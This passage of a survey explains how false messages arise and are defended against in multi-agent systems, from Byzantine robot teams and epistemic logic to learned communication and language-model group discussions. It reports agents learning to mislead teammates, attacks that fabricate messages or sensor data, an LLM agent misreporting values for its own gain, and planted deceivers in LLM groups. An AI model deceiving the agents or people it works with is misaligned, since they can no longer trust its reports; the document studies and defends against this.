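In case A, Carrier must go south, because Scout is working correctly. Carrier receives the same messages in case B, so it cannot tell the cases apart and goes south again. But in case B, Medic has received "north" from Scout and "Scout said south" from Carrier, exactly as it would if Carrier were faulty. By the same reasoning, Medic goes north, and two working robots split up. Sending more messages does not help, because the faulty robot can keep sending each robot messages consistent with what it sent that robot before.

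Adding a fourth robot, Digger, solves the problem. Scout sends its order to the other three robots, each of them tells the other two what it heard, and each follows the majority. If Scout orders "south" and Medic is faulty and reports "north", Carrier still hears "south" from both Scout and Digger, so it goes south. If Scout is faulty and sends "south" to two robots and "north" to the third, all three end up with the same three reports, two of which say "south", so they all go south.

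Signatures allow a team of three to succeed. In case A, Medic cannot produce a signed order from Scout to go north. In case B, Carrier and Medic show each other their signed orders, see that Scout has signed two different ones, and take a route they agreed on beforehand.

However, the two conditions concern agreement, not truth. If a working Scout relies on an old observation and orders everyone north, the team meets both conditions by driving to the fallen bridge. Signing the order doesn't prevent this, because a signature proves who made a claim, not that the claim is right.

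The team also needs enough communication links. Rincon Galeana and Schmid (2023), in *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, cite a result that when some members cannot talk directly, tolerating f faulty members requires a network that stays connected after the loss of any 2f members. For one faulty robot, this means that any two robots without a direct link need three routes between them with no intermediate robot in common. If messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement, even when the only possible fault is one member crashing.

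### The brain in a vat

A Byzantine fault can also affect what an agent perceives and remembers. Suppose Scout watches the bridge fall at 9:20 and every robot is working perfectly. Fruzsa (2024), in *Agents’ Knowledge and Its Limits in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, proves that an agent in Scout's position still does not know that the event occurred. The proof formalises the philosophical thought experiment of a brain in a vat, whose experiences are all artificial. For Scout, it has four premises:

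1. Scout knows something only if it is true in every possible situation where Scout has the same record of what it has done, seen and received.
2. At least one robot can be faulty, and it could be Scout.
3. A fault can put any false entries in Scout's record, and they look exactly like real ones.
4. The events in the record need not have happened. The other robots may have been idle all morning without being faulty, and no rule of the system excludes such a beginning.

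Premises 2 to 4 allow for a morning on which Scout sits in camp while a fault writes its whole record, including the fall of the bridge. Scout's record on the real morning is the same, so by premise 1 Scout does not know that the bridge fell, even if no fault occurred that morning.

For the same reason, Scout cannot know that it is working correctly or that another robot is faulty. If two or more robots can be faulty, it cannot know that another robot is working either. But it can sometimes discover its own fault, for example if its record contains an action that its instructions did not allow. If at most one robot can be faulty, Scout then knows that all the others are working.

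These limits matter because of the *Knowledge of Preconditions Principle*, which Moses formulated in 2015. If an action requires a condition to be true, the agent must know that it is true before acting. If Scout may raise the alarm only when the bridge has fallen, Scout can never raise it, because these limits prevent Scout from knowing that the bridge has fallen.

There are several ways out:

| Way out | What it gives up |
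|---|---|
| Assume that robots can only crash or lose messages | Premise 3, since records are then never false |
| Assume that Scout itself cannot be faulty | Premise 2, as far as Scout is concerned |
| Let Scout act on belief | The requirement that Scout know the bridge has fallen before acting |

*The Persistence of False Memory* (Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets, 2020) shows that an agent cannot rule out being a brain in a vat, even when agents have perfectly synchronised clocks.

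The third way out keeps all four premises but uses a special definition of belief, which Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, traces to Moses:

Bᵢφ = Kᵢ(correctᵢ → φ)

Agent i believes φ if it knows that either φ is true or i itself is faulty. Scout's record proves only that either the bridge fell or Scout is faulty, so Scout believes that the bridge fell. It can therefore follow the instruction "raise the alarm if you believe that the bridge has fallen". Its belief is true if it is working, and the team could not count on a faulty Scout to follow instructions anyway.

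This definition causes a problem when a robot discovers its own fault. The robot knows that correctᵢ is false, so it "believes" everything, including that the bridge has fallen. Fruzsa therefore proposes a stricter condition called *credence*, which requires the agent to believe φ and not know that it is faulty. Under this condition, a Scout with a damaged memory would stop raising alarms once it noticed the damage.

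### What one message tells the receiver

Suppose Carrier hears from Scout that the bridge has fallen. If Scout is working, it sent the message because it believes this. If Scout is faulty, it could have sent anything. Kuznets combines the two possibilities in the *hope* modality, where S stands for Scout and p for "the bridge has fallen":

H_S p = correct_S → B_S p

Carrier can conclude from the message only that *if* Scout is working correctly, Scout believes p. Even this conclusion depends on Carrier having actually received the message. In *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, Schlögl and Schmid (2023) therefore write the result as B_C H_S p, meaning that Carrier *believes* that Scout hopes p.

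The bridge may still be standing, because Scout may be faulty or honestly wrong, as in the truthful but false messages discussed earlier. In this logic, a correct agent's beliefs are true by definition, so an honest mistake also counts as a fault. If fog makes Scout see a fallen bridge where there is none, Scout is faulty even though it has followed its instructions perfectly.

An outdated observation can still be accurate for the time it was made. At 9:30, Scout's record that the bridge was open at 9:00 is compatible with a collapse at 9:20. In this strict sense of belief, Scout believes only that the bridge was open at 9:00, not that it is open now, and a working Scout would report only what it believes. Schlögl and Schmid's results cover facts that stay true once they are true, such as "the bridge was open at 9:00". A team whose robots send undated reports, such as "the bridge is open",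 therefore cannot rely on these results.

The name "hope" can be misleading, because a faulty agent hopes for everything, including contradictions. *A New Hope* (van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and Kuznets, 2022) therefore defines a faulty agent as one that hopes for a contradiction. In the paper's possible-worlds models, a faulty agent has no hope links. Losing all links was a defect when Carrier heard the truth about the bridge, but here the lack of links represents a fault.

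### Why f + 1 separate chains are enough

If Medic tells Carrier what Scout reported, Carrier learns even less than it would from Scout directly. It learns only that if Medic is working, Medic believes that, if Scout is working, Scout believes the bridge has fallen. One faulty robot makes the whole chain worthless. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) points out that a single Byzantine agent can start a false report and pretend to be passing it on.

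Several chains together can be enough. Schlögl and Schmid prove that if at most f agents are faulty, an agent believes a report once it has received it through more than f *disjoint* chains, meaning chains that have no member in common. The first observer counts as a member. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose Carrier is working and has received the report through f + 1 disjoint chains.
2. Each faulty agent belongs to at most one of these chains, so at most f chains contain a faulty agent.
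3. At least one chain therefore consists entirely of working agents. Carrier may not know which one.
4. In that chain, the last sender is working, so what it believes about the previous sender is true. The previous sender is working too, and so on back to the first observer, whose belief is also true.

The report is therefore true in every situation that fits Carrier's record and in which Carrier is working. By definition, Carrier believes it.

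Suppose at most one of five robots is faulty. Scout and Digger each see the fallen bridge. Scout tells Medic, and Digger tells Drone, the fifth robot. Medic and Drone then both call Carrier and say whom they heard it from. If Carrier is working, there are three possibilities:

| Faulty robot | Scout–Medic chain | Digger–Drone chain |
|---|---|---|
| none | reliable | reliable |
| Scout or Medic | unreliable | reliable |
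| Digger or Drone | reliable | unreliable |

One chain is reliable in every row, so Carrier believes that the bridge has fallen. Carrier only has to check its record of messages and doesn't need to build a possible-worlds model.

Now suppose Digger tells Medic instead of Drone, and Medic passes both reports to Carrier. There are still two witnesses, but a faulty Medic could have invented both reports, so Carrier should not believe them.

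The rule also fails if the chains share a first observer. Suppose only Scout has looked at the bridge, and it tells both Medic and Drone, who each tell Carrier. If Scout's camera is faulty, both chains carry the same mistake. Two separate routes from Scout were enough in the gossip protocol of Cignarale and colleagues because Scout's own value was right and the only possible error was one garbled call.

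The robots must also name their sources, or Carrier might count Scout's observation twice. Under this model's rules, a working Medic that has heard only from Scout may say only that Scout reported the bridge has fallen, not that the bridge has fallen.

Disjoint chains are sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose Scout's report reaches Carrier once through Medic and once through Digger. Drone's separate report goes through Medic and then Digger. Any two of these three chains share a robot, but no robot is in all three, so a single faulty robot leaves at least one chain intact and Carrier could safely believe the report.

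Carrier needs fewer chains once it has identified some of the faulty robots. Suppose at most two robots are faulty, so Carrier at first needs three chains. Digger then sends two contradictory accounts of its morning, which no working robot would do. Carrier believes that Digger is faulty, so at most one other robot is, and two chains without Digger are enough. If Medic and Drone then separately report that Scout is faulty, Carrier believes them. It has now found both faulty robots and can believe a report from Medic alone. A robot's report of its own fault needs no confirmation, since it would be true whether the robot was working or not.

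### When working members are wrong together

All of this depends on f being right. If Scout and Digger have the same badly designed camera and both wrongly see a fallen bridge in the fog, they count as two faulty robots. A Carrier that allows for only one faulty robot will believe their reports, even if the chains are disjoint.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) studies this risk in systems where several members must approve a proposal and each member's reasoning can give different answers to the same question. It defines an *epistemic fault* as a wrong judgment by a member that responds on time, follows the protocol and tells everyone the same thing. Members with different identities may make the same mistakes, so a group can approve something false even if no member is Byzantine in the usual sense.

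The paper therefore adds a separate limit on how many non-Byzantine members may approve the same invalid proposal. This limit depends on how confident the designer wants to be. If one rescue robot may be Byzantine and another may make an honest mistake, the same counting argument requires three disjoint chains. Allowing for honest mistakes is more realistic than assuming perfect perception, but the designer still has to estimate how often robots make the same mistake.

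### Acting together despite a faulty member

Carrier may believe that the bridge has fallen while Medic has not yet received enough reports. To act together, they can use a solution to the problem of *firing rebels with relay*, for which Rincon Galeana and Schmid give three requirements. If enough members observe a trigger event, all working members must eventually act. No working member may act unless a working member observed the event. If one working member acts, all of them must eventually act.

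Four robots can meet these requirements using a standard protocol, even if one of them is faulty. A robot sends an alert to everyone if it has seen the fallen bridge or has received alerts from two robots. It turns back once it has alerts from three robots, counting its own. If a working robot has three alerts, at least two came from working robots, which sent them to everyone. Every working robot therefore eventually receives two alerts and sends its own, so they all reach three. The faulty robot cannot cause a false alarm, because its single alert is not enough to make another robot send one.

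This works no matter how long messages take, provided they arrive, because the robots don't have to turn back at the same moment. Fruzsa finds that any solution requires *common eventual hope*, which is related to common knowledge but allows for faults and delays.

*Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025) considers the stricter case where all agents must decide in the same round. Its model of failures includes corrupted messages and memories. Agents that exchange everything they know need memories that grow exponentially with time, so the paper studies what they can achieve by exchanging less. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) uses software to analyse what agents know during such protocols, an analysis that researchers have mostly done by hand.

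### Senders of different types

Hope divides senders into those that are completely reliable and those whose messages mean nothing. Some unreliable senders are more informative than that. Kuznets illustrates this with an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If an islander b says φ, a listener who doesn't know b's type learns that

(knight_b → K_b φ) ∧ (knave_b → K_b ¬φ)

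For example, A says of itself and B, "At least one of us is a knave." If A were a knave, the statement would be true, but knaves never say anything true. So A must be a knight, and since its statement is therefore true, B is a knave.

The *creed* modality generalises this to any number of types. For each type the sender might have, the listener works out what must be true for a sender of that type to send the message, then combines the results as in the formula. Hope is the special case with two types, where a working sender must believe the message and a faulty one can send anything.

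Suppose Digger has one of two programs, and Carrier doesn't know which. A cautious Digger reports "down" only if it has seen the fallen bridge, while a nervous one reports "down" unless it has seen the bridge standing. Carrier therefore learns little from a "down" at first. If Carrier later learns that Digger is cautious, the same message becomes evidence that the bridge has fallen. Carrier can reason this way without knowing everything about how each program behaves. For each program, it uses the strongest condition it knows must hold before Digger sends the message, so it learns less when it knows little about the program. Kuznets describes research on creed as in its initial stages.

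### Repairing a faulty robot

The methods so far limit the damage that faulty agents can do, but leave them faulty. If more than f members fail during a long mission, the guarantees no longer hold. The alternative is to find faulty agents, repair them and return them to the team. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues, 2024) presents the first logic that describes how a repair changes both which agents are faulty and what they know.

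Each repair has a formula for every agent that determines in which worlds the agent works afterwards. Suppose Scout checks Medic, and a repair follows if Scout finds a fault. The formula for Medic is then "Medic was already working, or Scout found a fault". Medic cannot see the result of the check, so it considers two worlds possible:

| World | Medic before the repair | Medic after the repair |
|---|---|---|
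| Scout found no fault | working | working |
| Scout found a fault | faulty | working |

Before the repair, Medic does not know whether it is working. After the repair, it is working in both worlds, so it knows that it is working. This does not contradict the brain-in-a-vat result, because the example leaves out worlds in which Medic only imagines that there is a repair procedure.

In this example, everyone knows the rule for the repair, as they might if a central unit were in charge. The logic also covers private repairs, where agents may be unsure what has happened to their teammates. If Carrier does not know whether Medic has been repaired, Carrier may keep ignoring Medic's correct reports.

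A repaired robot can still have false beliefs. If Medic's faulty camera made it wrongly mark a bridge as open on its map, replacing the camera does not correct the map. The logic therefore has a separate step that changes the facts in an agent's memory. In practice, an agent can recover by replacing its memory with a version that most of its teammates support. But if, before the repair, Medic told its teammates that the bridge was open and they believed it, the majority's version may contain the same mistake.

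Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use the logic to check whether a repair plan is correct, not whether a robot carries it out correctly. A designer could check, for example, that a repair never makes a working robot faulty and that the information a robot needs to recover is available. Their worked examples have only two agents, although they say extending them to more is usually straightforward.

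## False messages in teams that learn their own signals

So far, the robots' messages have had fixed meanings. "The bridge is open" means the same to Scout as to Carrier, so anyone can check it by looking at the bridge. Agents can also learn what to send. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents try actions, and training adjusts their neural networks to make the actions that led to rewards more likely. If the designer adds a communication channel, each network also produces a message, usually a list of numbers called a vector, which its teammates' networks take as input. Nobody tells the agents what the numbers should mean. When a receiver does badly, training can trace the error back through the channel and change how the sender encodes what it sees, until the team has a code that works.

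*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) gives the example of two cars that must cross an intersection without seeing each other. The cars might learn to send their coordinates at every step, or to signal only when they enter and leave. An engineer looking at the message vectors can't easily tell which they learned.

### What makes a vector false

Andreas and colleagues define the meaning of a message as the belief it would produce in a listener who knows how the sender tends to signal. If the sender has observed x_a, the listener has observed x_b, and the message is z, this belief is

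p(x_a | z, x_b) ∝ p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b)

Suppose the bridge is down 20 percent of the time. Scout has learned to send a certain vector 95 percent of the time when the bridge is down and 5 percent of the time when it is open. When Carrier receives this vector, it should put the probability that the bridge is down at 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 0.83. So the vector means roughly "the bridge is probably down", although no one assigned it that meaning.

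One way to test whether a message is false is to decode what receivers infer from it and compare that with the facts. This test ignores the sender's beliefs and motives, so it can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. In practice, researchers often train a separate network, called a decoder, that takes each message vector and reconstructs what the sender saw.

### One selfish agent in a cooperative team

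Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used such a decoder to show that agents can learn to send false messages without anyone programming them to. Their simulated agents move on a grid and see only their surroundings. Each sends a vector to the agents within range, which combine the vectors they receive and pass the result on. There were three tasks:

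- *Coverage*: six agents explore an area full of obstacles, and each earns a point for entering a cell that no agent has visited.
- *Split coverage*: a wall with one gap divides the area, and only cells in the right half earn points.
- *Path planning*: 16 agents in a model warehouse each have a goal and earn a point for every time step they spend there. Two agents can't occupy the same cell.

The researchers first trained a team to maximise everyone's total reward. They then replaced one member with a self-interested agent and trained only that agent, to maximise its own reward. It could send messages to the others in one version but not in another. Finally, they let the rest of the team resume training. The table shows average returns per agent.

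| Task | Agent | Cooperative team | Newcomer can't send | Newcomer can send | Team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | team member | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage | newcomer | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | team member | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Split coverage | newcomer | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | team member | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
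| Path planning | newcomer | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Being able to send messages more than doubled the newcomer's return in every task and reduced the team's. After retraining, the team recovered most of its loss, and the newcomer earned less than when it couldn't send messages.

The decoded messages show how the newcomer did this. The cooperative agents sent vectors that matched what they had seen, while the newcomer sent vectors that misstated its coverage and, in path planning, its goal.

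The decoder had learned only from cooperative agents' messages, so a mismatch could just mean that the newcomer used a different code. But the receivers had learned only the cooperative code too, and their networks did not change while the newcomer trained. Blumenkamp and Prorok also decoded what the receivers computed after combining all the messages. When the newcomer could send, the receivers' maps of the explored area became wrong, which is better evidence that the receivers were misled.

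### Why competition matters

Selfishness alone did not produce false messages. In a further experiment, a wall separated the newcomer from the others, so they could not compete for cells but could still communicate. Being able to send messages made no difference to anyone's return in this setup, though it had made a large difference when the newcomer was on the same side as the others. This is only one environment, but the result makes sense, because an agent that ignores its teammates' rewards has no reason to mislead them unless it gains by doing so.

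If Scout, Carrier and Medic share one reward for getting the supplies across, none of them gains by misleading the others. If their operator instead rewarded each robot for the survivors it found, Scout could gain by sending the others to empty areas. Competition has had similar effects in other systems. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) cites a 2007 study by Floreano and colleagues in which robots competing for food developed misleading signals. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a language-model agent that misreported values to keep the best targets for itself.

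Blumenkamp and Prorok leave open what happens when both sides keep learning. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a theoretical model in which an adviser learns from rewards and a decision maker always responds optimally. If the two share interests, the adviser's messages become informative even if they start out uninformative. When their interests conflict, behavior cycles indefinitely, and the messages remain highly informative throughout. A receiver that keeps adapting may therefore still learn a lot from a sender with different interests, but a robot whose training ended before its mission doesn't have this protection.

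### Detecting and rebuilding messages

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) studied a hostile sender instead of a selfish one in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*. They took teams trained with three existing communication methods and picked one agent at random. They left its actions unchanged but trained its messages to reduce the team's reward.

In a hunting game, three predators had to catch six prey, and each catch needed at least two predators. Random changes to the messages did little harm at first, but trained changes cut the team's return by 40 percent in one version and 33 percent in another. In an easy traffic task, the success rate fell from 99.9 to 87.2 percent. Xue and colleagues showed that the messages were harmful, but they did not decode them to find out what receivers falsely inferred.

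Their defence is a filter with two parts. A detector estimates whether each message has been tampered with, and a second network tries to restore suspicious messages to what the sender would normally have sent. The filter trains on examples labelled as altered or unaltered. It raised success in the easy traffic task to 96.4 percent and brought the hunting team's return close to its original level. Both parts were necessary, because the team recovered poorly without a working detector or with random messages in place of the restored ones.

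The filter stopped working well once the hostile agent could adapt to it. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and retrained the attacker, the hunting team's return dropped again, by about 30 and 20 percent. They therefore treated the problem as a game in which attacker and defender repeatedly train against mixtures of each other's earlier strategies. Defenders trained this way did modestly better in all six main comparisons, with gains of about 2 and 11 percent in the hunting game.

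### Comparing messages with behavior

A receiver can also check whether a sender acts as if its own message were true. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, have agents send their observations in readable form. The receiver works out what it would do if it had made the reported observation, and how much worse the sender's actual action would be in that situation:

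difference = V(s, expected action) − V(s, observed action)

Here s is the reported situation, and V is the receiver's estimate of how good an action is in that situation. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the action counts as inconsistent with the message.

Suppose Scout reports an open bridge and then heads for the tunnel. The earlier payoffs were 10 for the open bridge and 6 for the tunnel, a difference of 4. If the threshold is 2, Carrier lowers its trust in Scout. Trust starts at 1, and each observed action raises or lowers it by an amount that depends on the sender's record so far.

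Piazza and Behzadan tested this behavior check on the coverage task with one self-interested and three cooperative agents. The check did about as well as a filter that had learned to recognise normal messages. When the cooperative agents retrained and changed how they communicated, the filter became ineffective but the check kept working. However, the check distrusted cooperative agents more often than it trusted the self-interested one.

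The check also requires the receiver to know how a cooperative sender would act, which is easiest if all agents follow the same policy. Carrier can't expect Scout to drive like Carrier if they have different jobs. And the check tests sincerity more than truth. If Scout believes that the fallen bridge is open and drives towards it, its behavior fits its false message. A hostile Scout could also pass the check by driving towards the bridge.

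### A guarantee when most messages are sound

Other defences limit the influence of false messages without identifying them. The method in Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, works in three steps:

1. During training, the agent learns to act on a random subset of k messages instead of all of them.
2. During the mission, it works out what it would do for every possible subset of that size.
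3. It takes the action that most subsets favour, or the median if actions are numbers, such as speeds.

With nine agents, each receives eight messages, which form 28 subsets of two (k = 2). If two messages are false, 15 subsets contain neither and 13 contain at least one. Because the 15 sound subsets are a majority, the median of the speeds suggested by all 28 must lie within the range the sound ones suggest. For a choice such as bridge or tunnel, the winner needs at least 14 votes to guarantee that at least one came from a sound subset.

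The guarantee requires that fewer than half the messages an agent receives are corrupted. If the agent is choosing between separate actions, one action must also be a clear enough winner. Even then, the guarantee is only that some set of uncorrupted messages would have led to a similar decision, which can still be wrong because of an honest mistake.

Sun and colleagues tested teams of nine and ten agents. Defended agents earned about as much with one or two corrupted messages as with none. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that didn't communicate. Most of these tests used fixed message formats, but the defense also worked with learned messages in an image-recognition task.

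The method assumes that honest messages overlap. Suppose Carrier receives one message each from Scout, Medic and Digger, and only Scout has seen the fallen bridge. To tolerate one false message, Carrier must use k = 1, so each message gets one vote. If Carrier would take the bridge unless warned, Medic's and Digger's messages each produce a vote for the bridge, and Scout's true warning loses two to one. In the original team of three, Carrier receives only two messages, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one false message.

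### Robustness in 2026

Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, replace learned vectors with ones that have a readable structure. Each concept, such as "bridge", "state" or "down", gets its own long vector. One operation binds a property to its value, then binds the result to an object. Another adds several such facts together. To read the state of the bridge, a receiver reverses the binding and looks for the closest known value. Most concept vectors differ so much that moderate noise rarely turns one into another.

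The table compares success rates, in percent, before and after the strongest one-step alteration tested. The voting column gives results for Sun and colleagues' method combined with an existing communication method.

| Task | Structured messages | Voting over subsets | Earlier robust neural messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor task, four agents | 100 → 92.7 | 5.3 → 0 | 99.3 → 0 |
| First combat game | 67.2 → 18.6 | 48.9 → 15.1 | 16.3 → 0.5 |
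| Second combat game | 79.0 → 25.1 | 77.8 → 6.2 | 64.5 → 0.8 |

Structured messages work very well in the corridor but still lose most of their value in the combat games. Voting fails in the corridor even without interference, because every message there is essential. Structure protects messages only from changes in transit, not from a mistaken or dishonest sender.

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has agents compare messages over two hops to identify and discard altered ones, but the method covers the parameters agents exchange while learning, not the signals they use to act. Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that robustness to random faults isn't enough, because an intelligent opponent can send small, plausible falsehoods just when a team is replanning or handing over tasks. Their paper contains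 no experiments, but results from Xue and colleagues' hunting game support the distinction, since random changes did little harm and trained ones did a lot.

### Vehicles that share what they perceive

Connected vehicles can share sensor data to see around obstacles. In many designs, they share *feature maps*, learned signals from the middle of a perception network that people can't read directly. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) showed that one vehicle sending false data could make others detect objects that weren't there or miss ones that were. The attack succeeded in more than 86 percent of simulated cases and, in tests with three real vehicles, caused hazards such as hard braking and collisions.

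In this defence, each vehicle also shares a map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver looks for places that one vehicle marks as free and another marks as occupied, then checks the detected objects against the combined map. This caught 91.5 percent of the false data, with false alarms below 3 percent, but it needs at least one honest vehicle with a view of the disputed place.

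Later work suggests that figure is optimistic. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports that existing defences caught fewer than 13 percent of subtler falsifications. A new defence that concentrates on objects relevant to driving decisions caught 58 to 84 percent, with 5 percent false alarms. Disagreement between vehicles doesn't prove that one is dishonest. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could make honest vehicles see the same object differently, so that defences wrongly flagged a chosen honest vehicle in up to 88 percent of scenarios. Ignoring disputed areas when assigning trust reduced the attack's success by 35 to 100 percent.

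Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, compare sharing with not sharing at all. They simulated five vehicles, two of them sending corrupted data, and measured how precisely the receiving vehicle detected objects. The figures are for one standard way of combining the data:

| Situation | Average precision (percent) |
|---|---|
| Honest sharing | 80.7 |
| Corrupted sharing, no defence | 10.7–17.0 |
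| Corrupted sharing, with defence | 68.8–71.9 |
| One vehicle alone | 56.4 |

Sharing without a defence was far worse than driving alone, but sharing with the defence was better than driving alone. The defence splits the vehicles into two groups, checks whether each group's picture resembles the one from the previous moment, and over time identifies vehicles whose groups never pass. It doesn't require any particular vehicle to be trustworthy, even the one running the check, but it does require the first picture to be correct.

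### Do these agents have beliefs?

A learned network contains no list of statements it treats as true, which is one reason to avoid the word "belief." Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that such agents don't explicitly compute the probabilities that define a message's meaning. On a rival view, a message's meaning is the behavior it causes. On that view, deception doesn't require belief either. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* cites Bond and Robinson's 1988 definition of deception as false communication that benefits the communicator. Engineers also use "belief" loosely. Piazza and Behzadan use it for a trust score, and Imani and Lan use it for an internal state that links perception to coordination.

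But Andreas and colleagues point out that people don't explicitly compute these probabilities either, and that both people and suitably trained networks can behave as if they did. Behavior alone can also be a poor guide to meaning. In one of their examples, a listener must pull a lever according to the size of a shape, but its language has words only for "few sides" and "many sides". To make it pull the right lever for a hexagon, a translator has to say "few sides", so the listener acts correctly but gets a false idea of the shape.

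It seems fair to say that the receivers in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment had beliefs, in the modest sense that they took things to be true. Their networks contained a map of the explored area. False messages made this map wrong, and the receivers' returns fell. This evidence is incomplete because a decoder can find information that a network doesn't use. A stricter test would change only the map inside the network and check whether the agent then moved differently.

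The case is weaker for the sender. The newcomer had access to its true position and coverage, but nothing in the experiment shows that it represented what the others believed. It may only have learned which vectors were followed by higher rewards. Its messages were false by the decoding test, but this isn't enough to show that it was lying.

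## Measured spread of misinformation among language-model agents

Language-model agents send each other ordinary sentences, so researchers can read what a false message claims and count the agents that cite, endorse and repeat it. They usually plant a falsehood in a group discussion and compare the outcome with that of a discussion without it.

### One lying witness among five

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents on 120 short stories in which characters move an object between containers. Each agent plays one character and knows only what that character saw. Together they must work out where the object ended up.

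In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. Hannah and Lucas see the last move. Mason sees the turnip at the start and sees Hannah move it to the bottle, but misses the last move. Amelia and Ella know only about the beginning.

The researchers ran each story under two conditions. In the honest runs, all five agents tell the truth. In the deceptive runs, one of the two agents that saw the last move lies about where the object is. The lie takes one of three forms, with 40 stories for each:

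- The deceiver invents a further move.
- It pretends to have watched for longer than it did, which makes an earlier location look like the latest one.
- It claims that a true but outdated report reached it after the last move.

The agents first vote privately based on what they saw. They then read everyone's testimony and vote again. Three rounds of public discussion follow, with a private vote after each. Agents may vote "unknown" in any vote. Yan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, each in groups of five copies of the same model, for 360 runs per condition. They did not count the deceiver's vote, or the same character's vote in the honest runs, and required three of the other four agents for a majority.

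| Result after the last round | Honest runs | Deceptive runs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the false location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No consensus, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.5% | 42.2% |
| Majority for some other location | 0.6% | 0.3% |

When deception kept groups from the truth, they agreed on the false location (156 runs) about as often as they reached no consensus (152 runs). Grok-4.5 did best of the three models in the honest runs and worst in the deceptive ones, where its rate of true majorities fell by 79 percentage points.

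Majorities for the false location are better evidence of failure than the lack of majorities for the true one. Yan and colleagues checked that, if at most one agent is unreliable, exactly two accounts fit the testimony in each deceptive run, one in which the deceiver is unreliable and one in which the honest witness is. The agents were instructed to assume at most one unreliable source and to answer "unknown" if the evidence allowed two locations, so a perfect reasoner that had not seen the last move would have voted "unknown". By that standard, the groups that reached no consensus did fairly well, but the 43 percent that settled on the false location did not.

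### How the lie travelled

In the first private vote, no group had a majority for the truth, and more than 75 percent of votes were "unknown". After the agents read the testimony but before they discussed it, the gap in the rate of true majorities between honest and deceptive runs was already about 85 percent of its final size. Discussion further raised the rate of true majorities by 11 percentage points in the honest runs and the rate of false majorities by 16 percentage points in the deceptive runs.

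Yan and colleagues also traced how the three agents that had not seen the last move used the two witnesses' testimony. These agents cited both witnesses about equally often, but 70.7 percent of their statements endorsed the false location the deceiver reported, while 25.4 percent endorsed the true location the honest witness reported.

The researchers measured relaying by counting the steps from each statement back to the original testimony. A statement that cites the testimony directly is one step away, and a statement that cites that statement is two. By the third round, statements that carried only the true testimony were 1.33 steps away on average, and those that carried only the false one were 2.66. The agents were increasingly citing each other's repetitions of the lie, which can lead them to count the same testimony more than once. Of the agents that relied only on the true testimony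 in the first round, 83 percent had picked up the false one by the second, while only 38 percent of those that relied only on the false testimony had picked up the true one. Fewer than 45 percent of agents that carried both testimonies voted for the true location.

In a follow-up with GPT-5.5, removing the deceiver after its testimony but before the discussion did not help much. When the testimony contained nothing relevant, the other four agents found the truth in 93 of 120 runs. When it was false, they found the truth in 37 of 120, about as often as when the deceiver stayed to argue. In the last round, 273 honest agents across these 120 runs still cited the false testimony, and 197 of them endorsed the location it gave. When the deceiver stayed, the main difference was that the false testimony was cited more often.

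In another follow-up, three observers with no evidence of their own read the finished discussions. They reached a true majority in 32 runs and a false one in 18, compared with 31 and 51 for the participants. When the observers commented during each round, false majorities fell by 90 percent overall, but true majorities fell too. The observers cited both testimonies about as often as the participants did, but rarely endorsed either. Yan and colleagues describe them as cautious but not corrective. Caution was the right response because the testimony ruled out neither account, and a correction would have required evidence that the observers didn't have.

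### When nobody lies

An agent can also mislead its group in good faith because it has read something false. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied this case using MINT, a collection of 10,278 false passages written by a language model for 1,142 questions. The questions cover common sense, moral judgment and factual knowledge. One question is which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia, but the false passages steer the reader towards Laos, whose code is 856.

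The study tested three open-weight models: Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. A false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant or empty passages of similar length typically lowered it by at most 6 points, so distraction alone doesn't explain the loss. The loss was similar whether the false passage read like a rumour, a news hoax or a conspiracy theory.

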